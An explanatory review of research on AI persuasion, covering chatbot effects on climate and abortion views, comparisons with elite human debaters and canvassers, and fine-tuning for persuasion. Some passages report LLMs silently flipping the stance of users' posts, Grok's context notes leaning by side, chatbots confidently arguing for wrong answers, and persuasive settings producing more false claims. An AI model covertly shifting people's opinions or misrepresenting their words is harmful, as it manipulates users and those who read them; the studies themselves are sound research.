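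Newer models explain less of the difference between the studies' results than one might expect. The diet game used old models, but Lin and colleagues mostly used models of the same generation as GPT-4o. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 was about as persuasive as a human-made advert, so models of that period could already change opinions.

### Answering to please the researcher

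The participants in these studies were paid, and after a few messages it was obvious which side the chatbot was on. Some may have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers wanted them to. None of the experiments measured this directly, but several results limit how much of the effect it could explain.

A control conversation doesn't settle whether participants changed their minds or were just being obliging. It accounts for the general experience of talking to an AI in a study, but unlike a persuasive conversation, a chat about an unrelated topic such as recycling gives participants no hint about which way to move their ratings. Using two bots that argue opposite sides doesn't solve this, because an obliging participant could agree with whichever one they got.

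The bots without facts are a better test of whether participants were just trying to please. They promoted the same candidates as the bots with facts, presumably just as obviously, but the gap between them was less than half as large in Canada and less than a quarter as large in Poland. If people had mainly been trying to please, they should have moved about as far with either kind of bot. If so, compliance could account for at most about 4 of the 10 points in Canada and 2 in Poland. The pro-Nawrocki bot without facts even moved Nawrocki's own supporters 3.3 points towards his opponent, which a wish to please can't explain.

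The follow-up doesn't help much because the American effect that remained was too small to measure reliably. It should otherwise be a good test, since people have less reason to please a researcher a month later.

Signing a petition is harder to dismiss as politeness, because people gave their real details to a campaign that would email them. But they signed during the study, minutes after a chatbot had pressed them to, and some may have found it awkward to refuse. The signatures also don't show that the opinion ratings were sincere, because the strategies that changed ratings most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The donations are better evidence of sincerity because they came out of participants' own bonuses, but they rose by only 8p on average.

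## Can AI change views on climate change and abortion?

The chatbots in the last section had their largest effects on subjects that people had heard little about, but most adults have heard the arguments about climate change and abortion many times. Evidence could settle more of the climate dispute, because whether human activity is warming the planet is a factual question, while whether a fetus has a right to life is mostly a moral one. In experiments, chatbots have weakened people's doubts about climate change, but the effect is usually modest and largely fades within weeks. No published experiment seems to have measured people's views on abortion before and after they discussed it with an AI.

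### Early conversations with GPT-3

In the winter of 2021–22, before ChatGPT existed, Chen, Shao and colleagues had 3,290 online workers talk to GPT-3, then one of the most advanced LLMs, about either climate change or the Black Lives Matter movement (*Conversational AI and equity through assessing GPT-3's communication with diverse social groups*, 2024). The researchers did not instruct GPT-3 to persuade participants, who had to raise the subject themselves.

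The researchers defined sceptics as the quarter of participants who least accepted climate science. Sceptics liked the chatbot less than the other participants did and were less willing to continue the conversation or recommend the chatbot. But their acceptance of climate science, measured on a scale from 1 to 5, rose by 0.2 points more than the others' did.

Some of that rise may have nothing to do with GPT-3, because the lowest quarter probably included people whose first answers were careless. The researchers compared sceptics with other participants who had also chatted, but this doesn't remove the problem. Opponents of Black Lives Matter also moved more than its supporters, by 0.12 points, even though GPT-3 tended to state preferences to them without giving reasons.

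### Newer models and climate sceptics

Later experiments gave the AI a clear goal and added proper control groups. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) asked people to describe their main reservation about climate change. Some then talked to an LLM that tried to address it, some talked to an LLM about an unrelated topic, and others read a statement about the scientific consensus.

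The conversations substantially reduced people's conviction in their own reservation, but the consensus statement didn't. Both had small effects on general climate attitudes. The conversations did more than the statement to increase donations to a climate charity and willingness to make sacrifices. Republicans also shifted their views, though less than Democrats and independents. After a month, roughly 35% to 40% of the effect remained.

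The LLM mostly used facts. It rarely appealed to values or to sources from the person's own side, and people changed their views less when it did. This doesn't prove that such appeals made people less willing to change their views, because the LLM may have tried them on people who were already resisting the facts.

Hornsey and colleagues (2025), in *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism*, got weaker results from two experiments with sceptics. In the first, 949 people became slightly less confident in their sceptical views and slightly more willing to act after short conversations with ChatGPT. In the second, with 333 people, scepticism also fell and policy support rose, both modestly. Six rounds of conversation worked no better than three. Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* that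 the effect on scepticism had disappeared two weeks later.

Czarnek and colleagues measured specific reservations that people stated in their own words, while Hornsey and colleagues measured scepticism in general. A specific reservation is probably easier to shift, because someone can give up one objection and remain a sceptic. The samples also differed. Of the 1,947 people who named a reservation to Czarnek and colleagues, 10% said they felt overwhelmed by the problem, which is not really scepticism. Hornsey and colleagues also compared ChatGPT with a press release summarising climate science, so their effects exclude any change that sceptics would have shown just from reading the science.

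### An exception for the causes of climate change

In an experiment with GPT-4o, participants who held a false or unsupported political belief talked to the model about it for five rounds or five minutes. Natasha Goel, one of the researchers, writes in Tech Policy Press that 29% switched from an inaccurate statement to a more accurate one. Participants became less certain of every such belief popular among Democrats and of most of those popular among Republicans, but not of beliefs about the causes of climate change or the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. The climate result is unexpected if facts drive these shifts, because a belief about what causes climate change should then be among the easiest to move.

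The public has heard from scientists about climate change and abortion for years, so the people who still disagree have probably heard the main evidence and rejected either it or the scientists. A belief held by only a few participants could also look like an exception by chance.

Czarnek and colleagues' results don't contradict this as much as they seem to. Only 15% of their participants, or about 290 people, gave natural causes as their main reservation, and the researchers divided those people among three groups. Reservations could have weakened substantially on average even if the one about natural causes had barely changed.

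Sceptics may also never see the evidence, because they don't choose to read about it. In *Using generative AI to increase sceptics engagement with climate science*, researchers had an AI reword the headlines of climate research to appeal to sceptics. Those who engaged with the research as a result moved towards the scientific consensus. But even people willing to read the evidence may not be persuaded by it. *A thematic analysis of what Australians state would change their minds* found that people across the range of climate opinion said evidence and trusted sources could change their minds, but those at the extremes were more resistant to change.

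### From belief to policy and action

A person can accept climate science and still oppose a carbon tax, and the experiments suggest that an AI can change what people know or intend to do without changing the policies they support. Remshard and colleagues recruited 1,201 Americans who were already concerned about climate change and might be wrong about which actions help most. One group talked to a chatbot given climate data and told to personalise its advice. Others used an ordinary chatbot, searched the web or did nothing.

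The specialised chatbot made people about 0.2 SD better at ranking 14 actions by their effect on emissions than the ordinary chatbot or no intervention did. It didn't clearly improve rankings more than a web search, but it produced stronger intentions to take high-impact actions. The better rankings didn't explain the stronger intentions. Average support for nine climate policies was 85.8 in the specialised chatbot group and 85.3 in the group with no intervention. Participants already backed the policies strongly, so support had little room to rise.

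In *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), conversations with animated AI characters led people to choose more sustainable products on the spot, but had no significant effect on climate denial, policy support or donations. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), 1,654 people read either a factual climate report or an emotional AI-written letter from an imagined person or child in the future. The letters did no better than the report at raising policy support or getting people to donate a bonus to a reforestation charity, and personalising them made no detectable difference.

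Only Hornsey and colleagues' second experiment found any gain in policy support, and the gain was modest. This makes sense, because views on climate policy depend on who should pay and how much people today owe to people in the future, as well as on the science.

### The nearest evidence on abortion

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to an AI conversation about abortion, reported in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, though they didn't mention abortion until the conversations were over. They built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on overall well-being. Participants discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the chatbots and gave their own verdict on each.

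In the first study, 124 people moved towards the principles of whichever chatbot they had talked to. Afterwards the two groups differed by 0.90 SD in how strongly they followed moral rules and by 0.98 SD in how much they weighed outcomes. Two weeks later the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73 SD. The researchers take this as a sign that people had absorbed the arguments. But the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so the lasting differences may be partly due to people remembering their earlier verdicts.

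In the second study, 274 Americans either discussed the dilemmas with a chatbot or judged them alone, then rated 11 policies that their local government might introduce, including one guaranteeing the freedom to have an abortion. The rule-based chatbot made people follow moral rules more strongly, and the researchers estimate that this lowered their agreement with the abortion policy by 0.52 points on the rating scale (interval 0.23 to 0.88).

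This is an indirect effect, meaning only the part of the chatbot's influence that happens by changing people's attachment to rules. It is difficult to estimate because people who follow strict moral rules may be more likely to oppose abortion anyway, perhaps for religious reasons, and the estimate could include some of that existing link.

Another, simpler reason not to read the result as a shift against abortion is that, by the same route, the rule-based chatbot lowered agreement with nearly every other policy on the list, including compulsory organ donation, mandatory vaccination and gun restrictions. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this, because people who want to avoid doing wrong often prefer to leave things as they are. A proposal for a new abortion ban might have lost support too. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant indirect effect on any of the policies.

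### Other moral issues

Conversations with AI have changed people's views on other moral questions. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o argued for transgender rights in terms that matched each participant's moral values, and support rose. In *AI and Persuasion* (Costello, Pennycook and colleagues), an LLM carried out deep canvassing with American adults about undocumented immigrants. Right after the conversation, their prejudice was 0.12 SD lower and their support for pro-immigration policies was 0.14 SD higher than in a group that had talked about smartphones. Both effects are slightly larger than the lasting effect human canvassers had on attitudes to immigrants.

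These results may not apply to abortion, because people on each side already sympathize with either the pregnant woman or the fetus, and a story about one doesn't address concern for the other.

In *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a GPT-3.5 chatbot argued about policies that included legalising kidney markets. Its utilitarian, deontological, emotional and narrative arguments all shifted opinions at first, and most of the changes remained a week later. Many people see selling organs as a moral question, so moral content alone doesn't prevent opinions from changing. But the result may not extend to abortion, which many people have heard about for years, because few have heard about kidney markets for that long.

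### Can facts move only one of these disputes?

Facts weakened many reservations about climate change but, in Goel's experiment, not the belief about its causes, which concerns a question of fact as much as any of the reservations do. The evidence on climate change therefore only partly supports the idea that facts can change views on climate change but not on abortion.

The abortion debate also includes factual disagreements about how dangerous the procedure is compared with childbirth, when a fetus can feel pain, and whether bans reduce the number of abortions. A well-informed chatbot could answer someone who opposes abortion because they think it causes infertility, but medical evidence can't settle whether a fetus is a person from conception. A chatbot might correct many errors about abortion without changing opinions on the law, much as fact-checks corrected Trump supporters' beliefs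 without making them like him less.

Familiarity with the arguments probably matters as well. In *Reducing Polarization on Abortion, Guns and Immigration* (2022), people listened to recordings of others giving their views. About 10% said afterwards that they had changed their own, and this share differed little between the three subjects. Among those who hadn't changed their view on abortion, about 52% said they already knew the arguments and 40% found them unconvincing. The figures for guns were almost the same, at 51% and 44%. By this measure, views on abortion aren't unusually resistant to change, although people's reports of changing their minds aren't very reliable.

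Moral conviction is another obstacle, but it depends on how a person sees the issue. *Moral and religious convictions* points out that Americans openly advertised abortion services and drugs until the late 1800s, with little protest. Some people still see abortion mainly as a practical or medical matter, and they may respond to evidence much as they would on any other policy.

For people who see abortion as a moral issue, learning which side a speaker is on can make the rest of the message less persuasive. *Disagreement Spillovers (2024)* tested this with messages about a Pacific trade agreement. Adding a stance on abortion that the reader rejected made an argument for the agreement about 13 percentage points less effective, and an argument against it about 20 points less effective. The messages didn't come from an AI, but if people react to chatbots in the same way, a chatbot that reveals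 a position on abortion could also lose credibility on the medical facts.

A single AI conversation about abortion would therefore probably have a small average effect, closer to the Harris and Trump result than to the one about psychedelic drugs. This is a guess based on findings on other subjects, but it wouldn't be hard to test with an experiment.

### Changing the opinions that people read

An AI can also alter the opinions people share without persuading those people. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine LLMs short texts that people had written on contested subjects. They instructed the models to turn arguments into social media posts or improve existing posts while keeping the user's voice and meaning. Software then classified the stance of each result as for or against.

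The table shows how often the text changed sides. The abortion figures cover posts that the models wrote from arguments, and the climate figures cover posts that the models improved. On climate, "for" means accepting that climate change is a real concern.

| Model | Abortion, against to for | Abortion, for to against | Climate, against to for | Climate, for to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.5% | 2.2% | 56.7% | 6.4% |
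| Gemma 3 27B | 37.0% | 1.7% | 53.7% | 3.9% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 33.2% | 3.3% | 50.1% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 3.2% | 47.3% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 22.4% | 2.7% | 28.6% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% | 3.0% | 36.7% | 4.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18.7% | 4.2% | 19.5% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 18.6% | 2.2% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 3.1% | 21.5% | 3.3% |

All nine models turned opposition to abortion into support far more often than the reverse. The rates were lower, at 6% to 18%, when the models improved existing posts about abortion, but the imbalance was in the same direction. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B took a post with the hashtag #AbortionIsMurder and returned one with #ProChoice.

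Some of these reversals are probably software errors, since the software classified only 84% of the human-written abortion arguments correctly. Others may have occurred because the models missed sarcasm. When one writer mocked alarm about cracking ice and added the hashtag #climatechangehoax, Ministral produced an earnest post about Arctic ice. The climate figures are also based on fewer texts. Still, when the researchers gave Gemma 3 12B a conservative outlook in its system prompt, its lean on abortion weakened and even reversed, which suggests that they were measuring a real lean.

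A writer would presumably notice if a post argued for the other side, but a smaller change of emphasis is easier to miss. The models leaned in mostly the same directions when they kept the writer's side. Readers of the post then see a slightly different opinion from the writer's, even though the writer's own opinion hasn't changed.

Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model to work out what this could do to a whole network:

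new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average of the opinions the person reads

Here λ is stubbornness, from 0 to 1, and the AI edits each opinion before others read it. Suppose λ is 0.3 and average support for abortion is 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI moves every post a fifth of the way towards 0.70, so at first people read posts that average 0.46. Their own opinions rise a little, so their next posts start higher, and the AI edits those too. If everyone has equal influence, average support settles at about 0.50. This is a rise of almost 0.10, although the AI's first edits raised the average post by only 0.06.

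In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 accounts, the shift on abortion reached 8.9 times the average initial tilt. But nobody measured actual readers' opinions, and the simulated users took every edited post at face value. LinkedIn has since withdrawn its AI tool for improving posts, which it had offered for more than two years.

Which side the AI favors depends on the product. The researchers also tested the instructions behind X's "Explain this post" button, which has Grok add context to other people's posts. They used 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Grok's points backed the writer's side about 24 percentage points more often when the post opposed abortion (interval 9 to 38). Much of the gap came from one line in X's instructions instructing Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives" if necessary. Without that line, the gap was no longer statistically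 significant.

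## Is AI more persuasive than skilled people?

Most of the experiments on elections, petitions and climate change compared people who talked to a persuasive chatbot with people who talked about something else. This comparison can show whether a chatbot changes opinions, but not whether a person would have done just as well in the same chat window. When researchers began to test this, the results varied a lot, and on average AI and people were about equally persuasive. In 2026, a much larger set of experiments found AI more persuasive than every group of people it was compared with, including champion debaters. Its lead over the debaters was about 5 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and disappeared when the AI had to write as slowly and briefly as they did.

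### GPT-4 and personal data

For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran 600 short online debates with 900 Americans. Each participant debated either GPT-4 or another participant on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and the researchers randomly assigned each person a side. In half of the debates, the opponent saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these details to make its arguments more convincing.

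GPT-4 had no clear advantage over a human opponent when it lacked the participant's personal details. When it had them, the odds that the participant reported higher agreement with their opponent's side were 81.2% greater than after a debate with a person (interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Human debaters who saw the same details did no better than those who didn't.

The paper also describes personalised GPT-4 as more persuasive 64.4% of the time, which is easy to misread. It is the same result in another form. An increase of 81.2% means odds of 1.812 to 1, and

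1.812 ÷ (1.812 + 1) ≈ 0.644

If each person who debated personalised GPT-4 were paired with someone who debated a human, GPT-4 would be the more persuasive opponent in about 64.4% of pairs, leaving out ties, where the two opponents were equally persuasive. Ties should be common on a five-point scale. If 40 of every 100 pairs were ties (an invented number), GPT-4 would be more persuasive in about 39 and the human in about 21. The 64.4% figure doesn't show what share of people GPT-4 persuaded. Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating* left out the condition about ties and reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive "about 64 percent of the time".

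In a simpler analysis in the same paper, the average advantage is 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or about 9 points out of 100. This is partly because the human debaters did badly. In every condition except personalised GPT-4, participants tended to move toward the side they had been told to argue, perhaps because they had just spent ten minutes defending it.

The evidence that personal data made the difference is also weaker than it first seemed. The original paper reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the data than without it, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew this claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error. Only the personalised version of GPT-4 beat people, but the gap between it and the ordinary version could be due to chance (P = 0.07). GPT-4 also had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage,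 so it wrote less than its human opponents. Later results suggest that this limit was a serious handicap.

### Paid persuaders and two meta-analyses

The people in those debates earned a flat fee, so they had no financial reason to try hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) added a financial incentive in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions while chatting to either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader. On each question, the persuader had to argue for an answer the researchers had assigned, which was right about half the time. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer.

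Quiz takers chose the answer their persuader was assigned to argue for 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. They would have chosen it about half the time without any persuasion, because people who took the quiz alone got about 70% of the questions right and the assigned answers were split evenly between right and wrong. Claude therefore raised the rate by about 18 percentage points and the human persuaders by about 10.

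Claude led the human persuaders by about 13 points on the first quiz question, but its lead shrank by roughly a point per question, while the human persuaders did equally well throughout. Quiz takers seem to have learned to distrust Claude after catching it arguing for a wrong answer. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall advantage over people, although Liu and colleagues had to compare it with the human persuaders from the earlier experiment.

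Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the human persuaders wrote 14. It also used more words like "absolutely" and "completely", and Liu and colleagues suggest that this confident wording explains some of its advantage. Such wording might work well in a quiz, where people aren't very attached to their first answer and a confident stranger may know the fact.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the GPT-4 debates and the quiz. On average, AI was 0.02 SD more persuasive than people (interval −0.05 to 0.09), which is no detectable difference. But an estimated 76% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the comparisons rather than chance, so AI may be more persuasive than people in some settings and less persuasive in others.

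The meta-analysis is also rather dated, since its search ended in May 2025 and its models run from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. Seven of its twelve comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation. When Hölbling and colleagues considered five factors together, AI did better in conversations than in single messages, but they warn that this pattern may not be real because they had only twelve results.

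In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) had a system of AI agents carry out a meta-analysis on nearly the same question. The agents' analysis used eight studies and found an advantage for AI of 0.14 SD (interval 0.06 to 0.23). The researchers call this close to the human-run result because the two estimates differ by less than 0.20 SD. That standard is generous, because 0.20 SD is larger than either estimate and only the agents' analysis found an advantage for AI. The agents also included an irrelevant study and allowed comparisons with something other than human persuasion, so the human-run analysis is the better guide to the evidence up to early 2025.

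### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

Unlike these studies, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against people chosen for their skill at persuasion. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. Several of the researchers had also worked on the petition experiments.

In the first three experiments, persuadees rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. The AI persuaders ran on six models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and were instructed to persuade mainly by giving information.

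The human persuaders came from four groups:

- The laypeople were 132 workers from Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies. They earned £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the best tenth, and had no time to prepare.
- The tournament winners were 87 of the most successful persuaders from a four-round contest with 1,154 entrants. They earned £24 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They also received a bonus for each conversation, averaging about £8, that depended on how well they did relative to the AI.
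- The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They earned £30 an hour and had similar bonuses and the same prizes. They had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research and five practice conversations, and they voted on which proposals everyone would argue for.
- The 19 professional canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour, received the issues a week in advance and competed for the same prizes.

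| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control group | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

The AI moved people's opinions by about 13 points, so the debaters had almost two-thirds of its effect. The debaters did only about a point better than the tournament winners, who were ordinary people with a talent for the task. Years of competitive debating therefore seem to add little in this kind of chat.

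Hackenburg and colleagues found no good evidence that averages like these hid a few exceptionally persuasive people. Their highest estimate for a single person was 9.9 points. Their method pulls individual estimates towards the group's average, because each person held too few conversations for a precise score. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, but chance alone would produce about 16 if everyone were exactly as persuasive as the AI.

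Hackenburg and colleagues also counted how many people changed sides. Among those who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group. This gap looks larger than the leads in the table because the percentages include everyone who changed sides, however little their opinion moved.

The AI's lead was also larger among people who started out less favourable to the proposal and among those who knew less about the issue. The difference by knowledge was small (a lead of 7.0 points among those who knew less, against 5.4 among those who knew more), but it is consistent with people changing their opinions partly because they are hearing arguments for the first time.

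### Coaching the debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues then invited the debaters back, and 43 returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and look through their past conversations to see how much each one had changed the persuadee's opinion. At any point in a conversation, they could also see what the AI would have written in their place.

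With coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more checkable factual claims. But they became only about 1.0 point more persuasive, which could be due to chance (interval −0.5 to 2.5). The AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 6.0 is higher than the 4.6 in the table because it compares the debaters only with the AI in their own experiment.) Since the debaters gained only about one point, some of this drop probably came from the AI doing slightly worse in the second experiment.

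Eight hours is a short time to learn a new way of arguing, and the debaters might have improved more with months of practice. But they had already seen exactly what the AI did, so unfamiliarity with its methods can't explain much of the remaining gap.

### Slowing the AI down

The debaters in the first experiment took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. To measure how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues paired some persuadees with a constrained AI that waited about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words per reply. The models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the limit each day to bring the overall average close to the debaters'.

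The constrained AI tied with the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The ordinary AI beat the constrained one by 4.2 points. The AI's lead over the debaters therefore seems to depend on how much text it can deliver in a given time.

Hackenburg and colleagues think throughput matters because it lets the AI fit in more facts. The ordinary AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the constrained AI made about 12. The people being persuaded rated the constrained AI's arguments about 12 points weaker, and their ratings of how much they had learned fell by a similar amount. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well their partner understood them fell by only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people's opinions moved. After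 adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders.

This explanation also fits some of the earlier results. GPT-4 had no clear lead when limited to a sentence or two, and Claude did better than people in the quiz while writing five times as much. DeepSeek is an exception, because it wrote more than three times as much as the human persuaders but had no clear overall advantage.

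Confident wording doesn't seem to explain the AI's lead. The AI used fewer words like "absolutely" than the human persuaders did, and adjusting for such words didn't reduce the lead. The human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. Deep canvassing also depends on stories and listening, but they may not work well in a typed chat with a stranger.

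The test changed speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more. Someone who waits 90 seconds for each short reply may lose interest, whatever it contains.

The constraint also made the AI seem more human, by 7.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale. In Tomaino's experiments, people argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI. The constrained AI may therefore have lost some of its advantage because people argued with it as they would with a person. This is hard to check because the researchers didn't ask persuadees whether they thought their partner was an AI.

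The claim counts don't fit perfectly either. The reported 54% rise was about 1.6 extra claims, so the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation. The constrained AI made about 12 and only tied with them. If going from 37 claims to 12 reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, making more than twice as many claims as the debaters should have put it ahead by perhaps 3 or 4 points. The debaters must have persuaded people more with each claim or made up the difference in some other way.

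It's also unclear why making more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one that matters to a particular person. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing its contents. An experiment could separate these explanations by varying only the number and relevance of the claims while keeping length and speed the same.

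### Raising money for charity

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Eighteen canvassers from the fundraising firm AppcoUK competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. The firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. After a chat of about ten minutes, each persuadee could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, facts about an issue had been the least effective way to get signatures, so Claude was instructed to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves.

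Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and Claude raised it by 21.3p, a difference of 14.7p (interval 11.3p to 18.1p). More people donated after talking to Claude, and those who donated gave more. Participants also rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasion methods they were asked about, including emotional appeals. These ratings probably reflect a good overall impression of Claude more than seven separate skills.

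Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, published by the research group Forethought, objects that these donations were fractions of a pound and may not be a good guide to real giving. The criticism is fair, because AppcoUK's real donors gave an average of about £36, while the persuadees were giving away part of a bonus they had just received. The experiment shows that the AI's lead isn't limited to opinion ratings, but not that Claude would outperform a canvasser asking for £36.

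The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the persuadees again, and 2,782 of those from the first three experiments re-rated their opinions. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger. When people from the charity experiment received another £1, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much these people gave.

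Even a 1.9-point shift is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers so many months later. But it is small for a 14-minute conversation, and a campaign choosing between AI and human persuaders might care more about those 1.5 points than about the original lead.

### What a text chat leaves out

The chat rules also slowed the human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use AI-written text, and persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. The debaters had to retype anything they had prepared during their eight hours of research. A campaign volunteer pasting from a file of ready-made answers could send far more in the same time. If the AI's lead comes mostly from writing more, such a volunteer might close much of the gap.

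Speech could matter even more. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, including the time they spent reading and thinking, whereas people often talk at around 150. In 95 seconds, a debater could say nearly 240 words, close to the length of the AI's average message. An AI that spoke aloud would have to slow down to a speed people can follow. It might still choose better facts, but it would lose most of its advantage in word count.

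No published experiment seems to have compared AI with skilled people in spoken conversation. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people talked aloud with an AI about feminism, and their opinions became more favourable even when the AI had no instructions to argue for either side. The experiment had no human persuaders, however. Being heard or seen may not in itself make people much more persuasive, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text.

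The choice of topics also limits the result. All ten proposals concerned UK policy, and the debaters picked them because they expected to argue them well. AI led on every one, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. But the bots in the American presidential race moved people by only about 1.4 points each, and an AI with an effect that small could lead human persuaders by 5 points only if the humans moved people in the opposite direction from the one they intended.

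The people being persuaded were also paid volunteers who had agreed to talk with a stranger. Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Part of a canvasser's skill is getting someone to stop and listen, but the experiments provided willing listeners to both the AI and the human persuaders.

People may also listen differently to someone they know. A friend or a family doctor can draw on years of trust, which none of the human persuaders had. Linch counts relationship building, mass persuasion and deception as parts of persuasion, and guesses that current AI is somewhere between an average person and an average professional by that broader standard. The guess is based partly on how little influence AI persuasion seems to have had so far, because nobody has measured most of those abilities in AI and people side by side.

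## What does tuning a model for persuasion add?

The AI that beat the champion debaters ran on ordinary commercial models with instructions to persuade. Developers can also train a chatbot to be more persuasive, using conversations in which people changed their opinions. In the largest test so far, this training increased the effect of a small open model (one whose parameters anyone can download) by about 3 points out of 100, but that of commercial models by less than 1 point on average. Telling a model to use plenty of facts added about 2 points. The settings that persuaded people most also tended to produce the most false claims.

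*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, tested the effect of such tuning in three survey experiments. From December 2024 to May 2025, UK adults talked to one of 19 LLMs, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions without revealing that aim. The researchers count 76,977 participants, but only 42,357 different people took part, because many joined more than one experiment. Each person answered three questions about the position on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A control group chatted about subjects such as dogs or working from home.

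Hackenburg and colleagues randomly and independently varied the chatbot's size, training, persuasion strategy and the personal information it had about the user. People whose chatbot had personal information about them, for instance, talked to the same mix of models as people whose chatbot had none, so any difference between the two groups' opinions should come from the information.

### Model size

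Companies' large and small models differ in post-training as well as size, so random assignment alone can't isolate the effect of size. The researchers therefore gave ten open models, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. They measured size by the computation used in pre-training, which depends on the number of parameters and the amount of text.

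Among these ten models, each tenfold increase in computation was associated with 1.8 more points of persuasion (interval 1.4 to 2.3). The smallest model shifted people's opinions by 1.2 points and the largest by 8.7. But among models with their developers' own post-training, the same increase in computation was associated with only 0.3 more points, which was not clearly different from zero.

OpenAI released two versions of GPT-4o, in August 2024 and March 2025, that are thought to be the same size. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. According to the trend across all the models, a developer would need about a hundred times as much computation to gain 3.2 points, so OpenAI's changes to post-training seem to have mattered more than that increase would have. However, outsiders don't know what the company changed, and the computation figures for commercial models are rough. Hackenburg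 and colleagues give two figures for GPT-4o that differ by a factor of four.

### Copying successful conversations

The simplest way to train a model for persuasion is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts its parameters so that it imitates a set of examples. To choose the examples, the researchers predicted each person's final opinion from their first opinion, their politics and other characteristics. They then kept the quarter of conversations in which people's final opinions were furthest above the prediction, excluding conversations with the weakest models. They used the resulting 9,270 conversations to train two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

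Tuning a model for persuasion made almost no difference. The tuned models were 0.26 points more persuasive than the untuned ones, which could easily be chance (interval −0.2 to 0.7).

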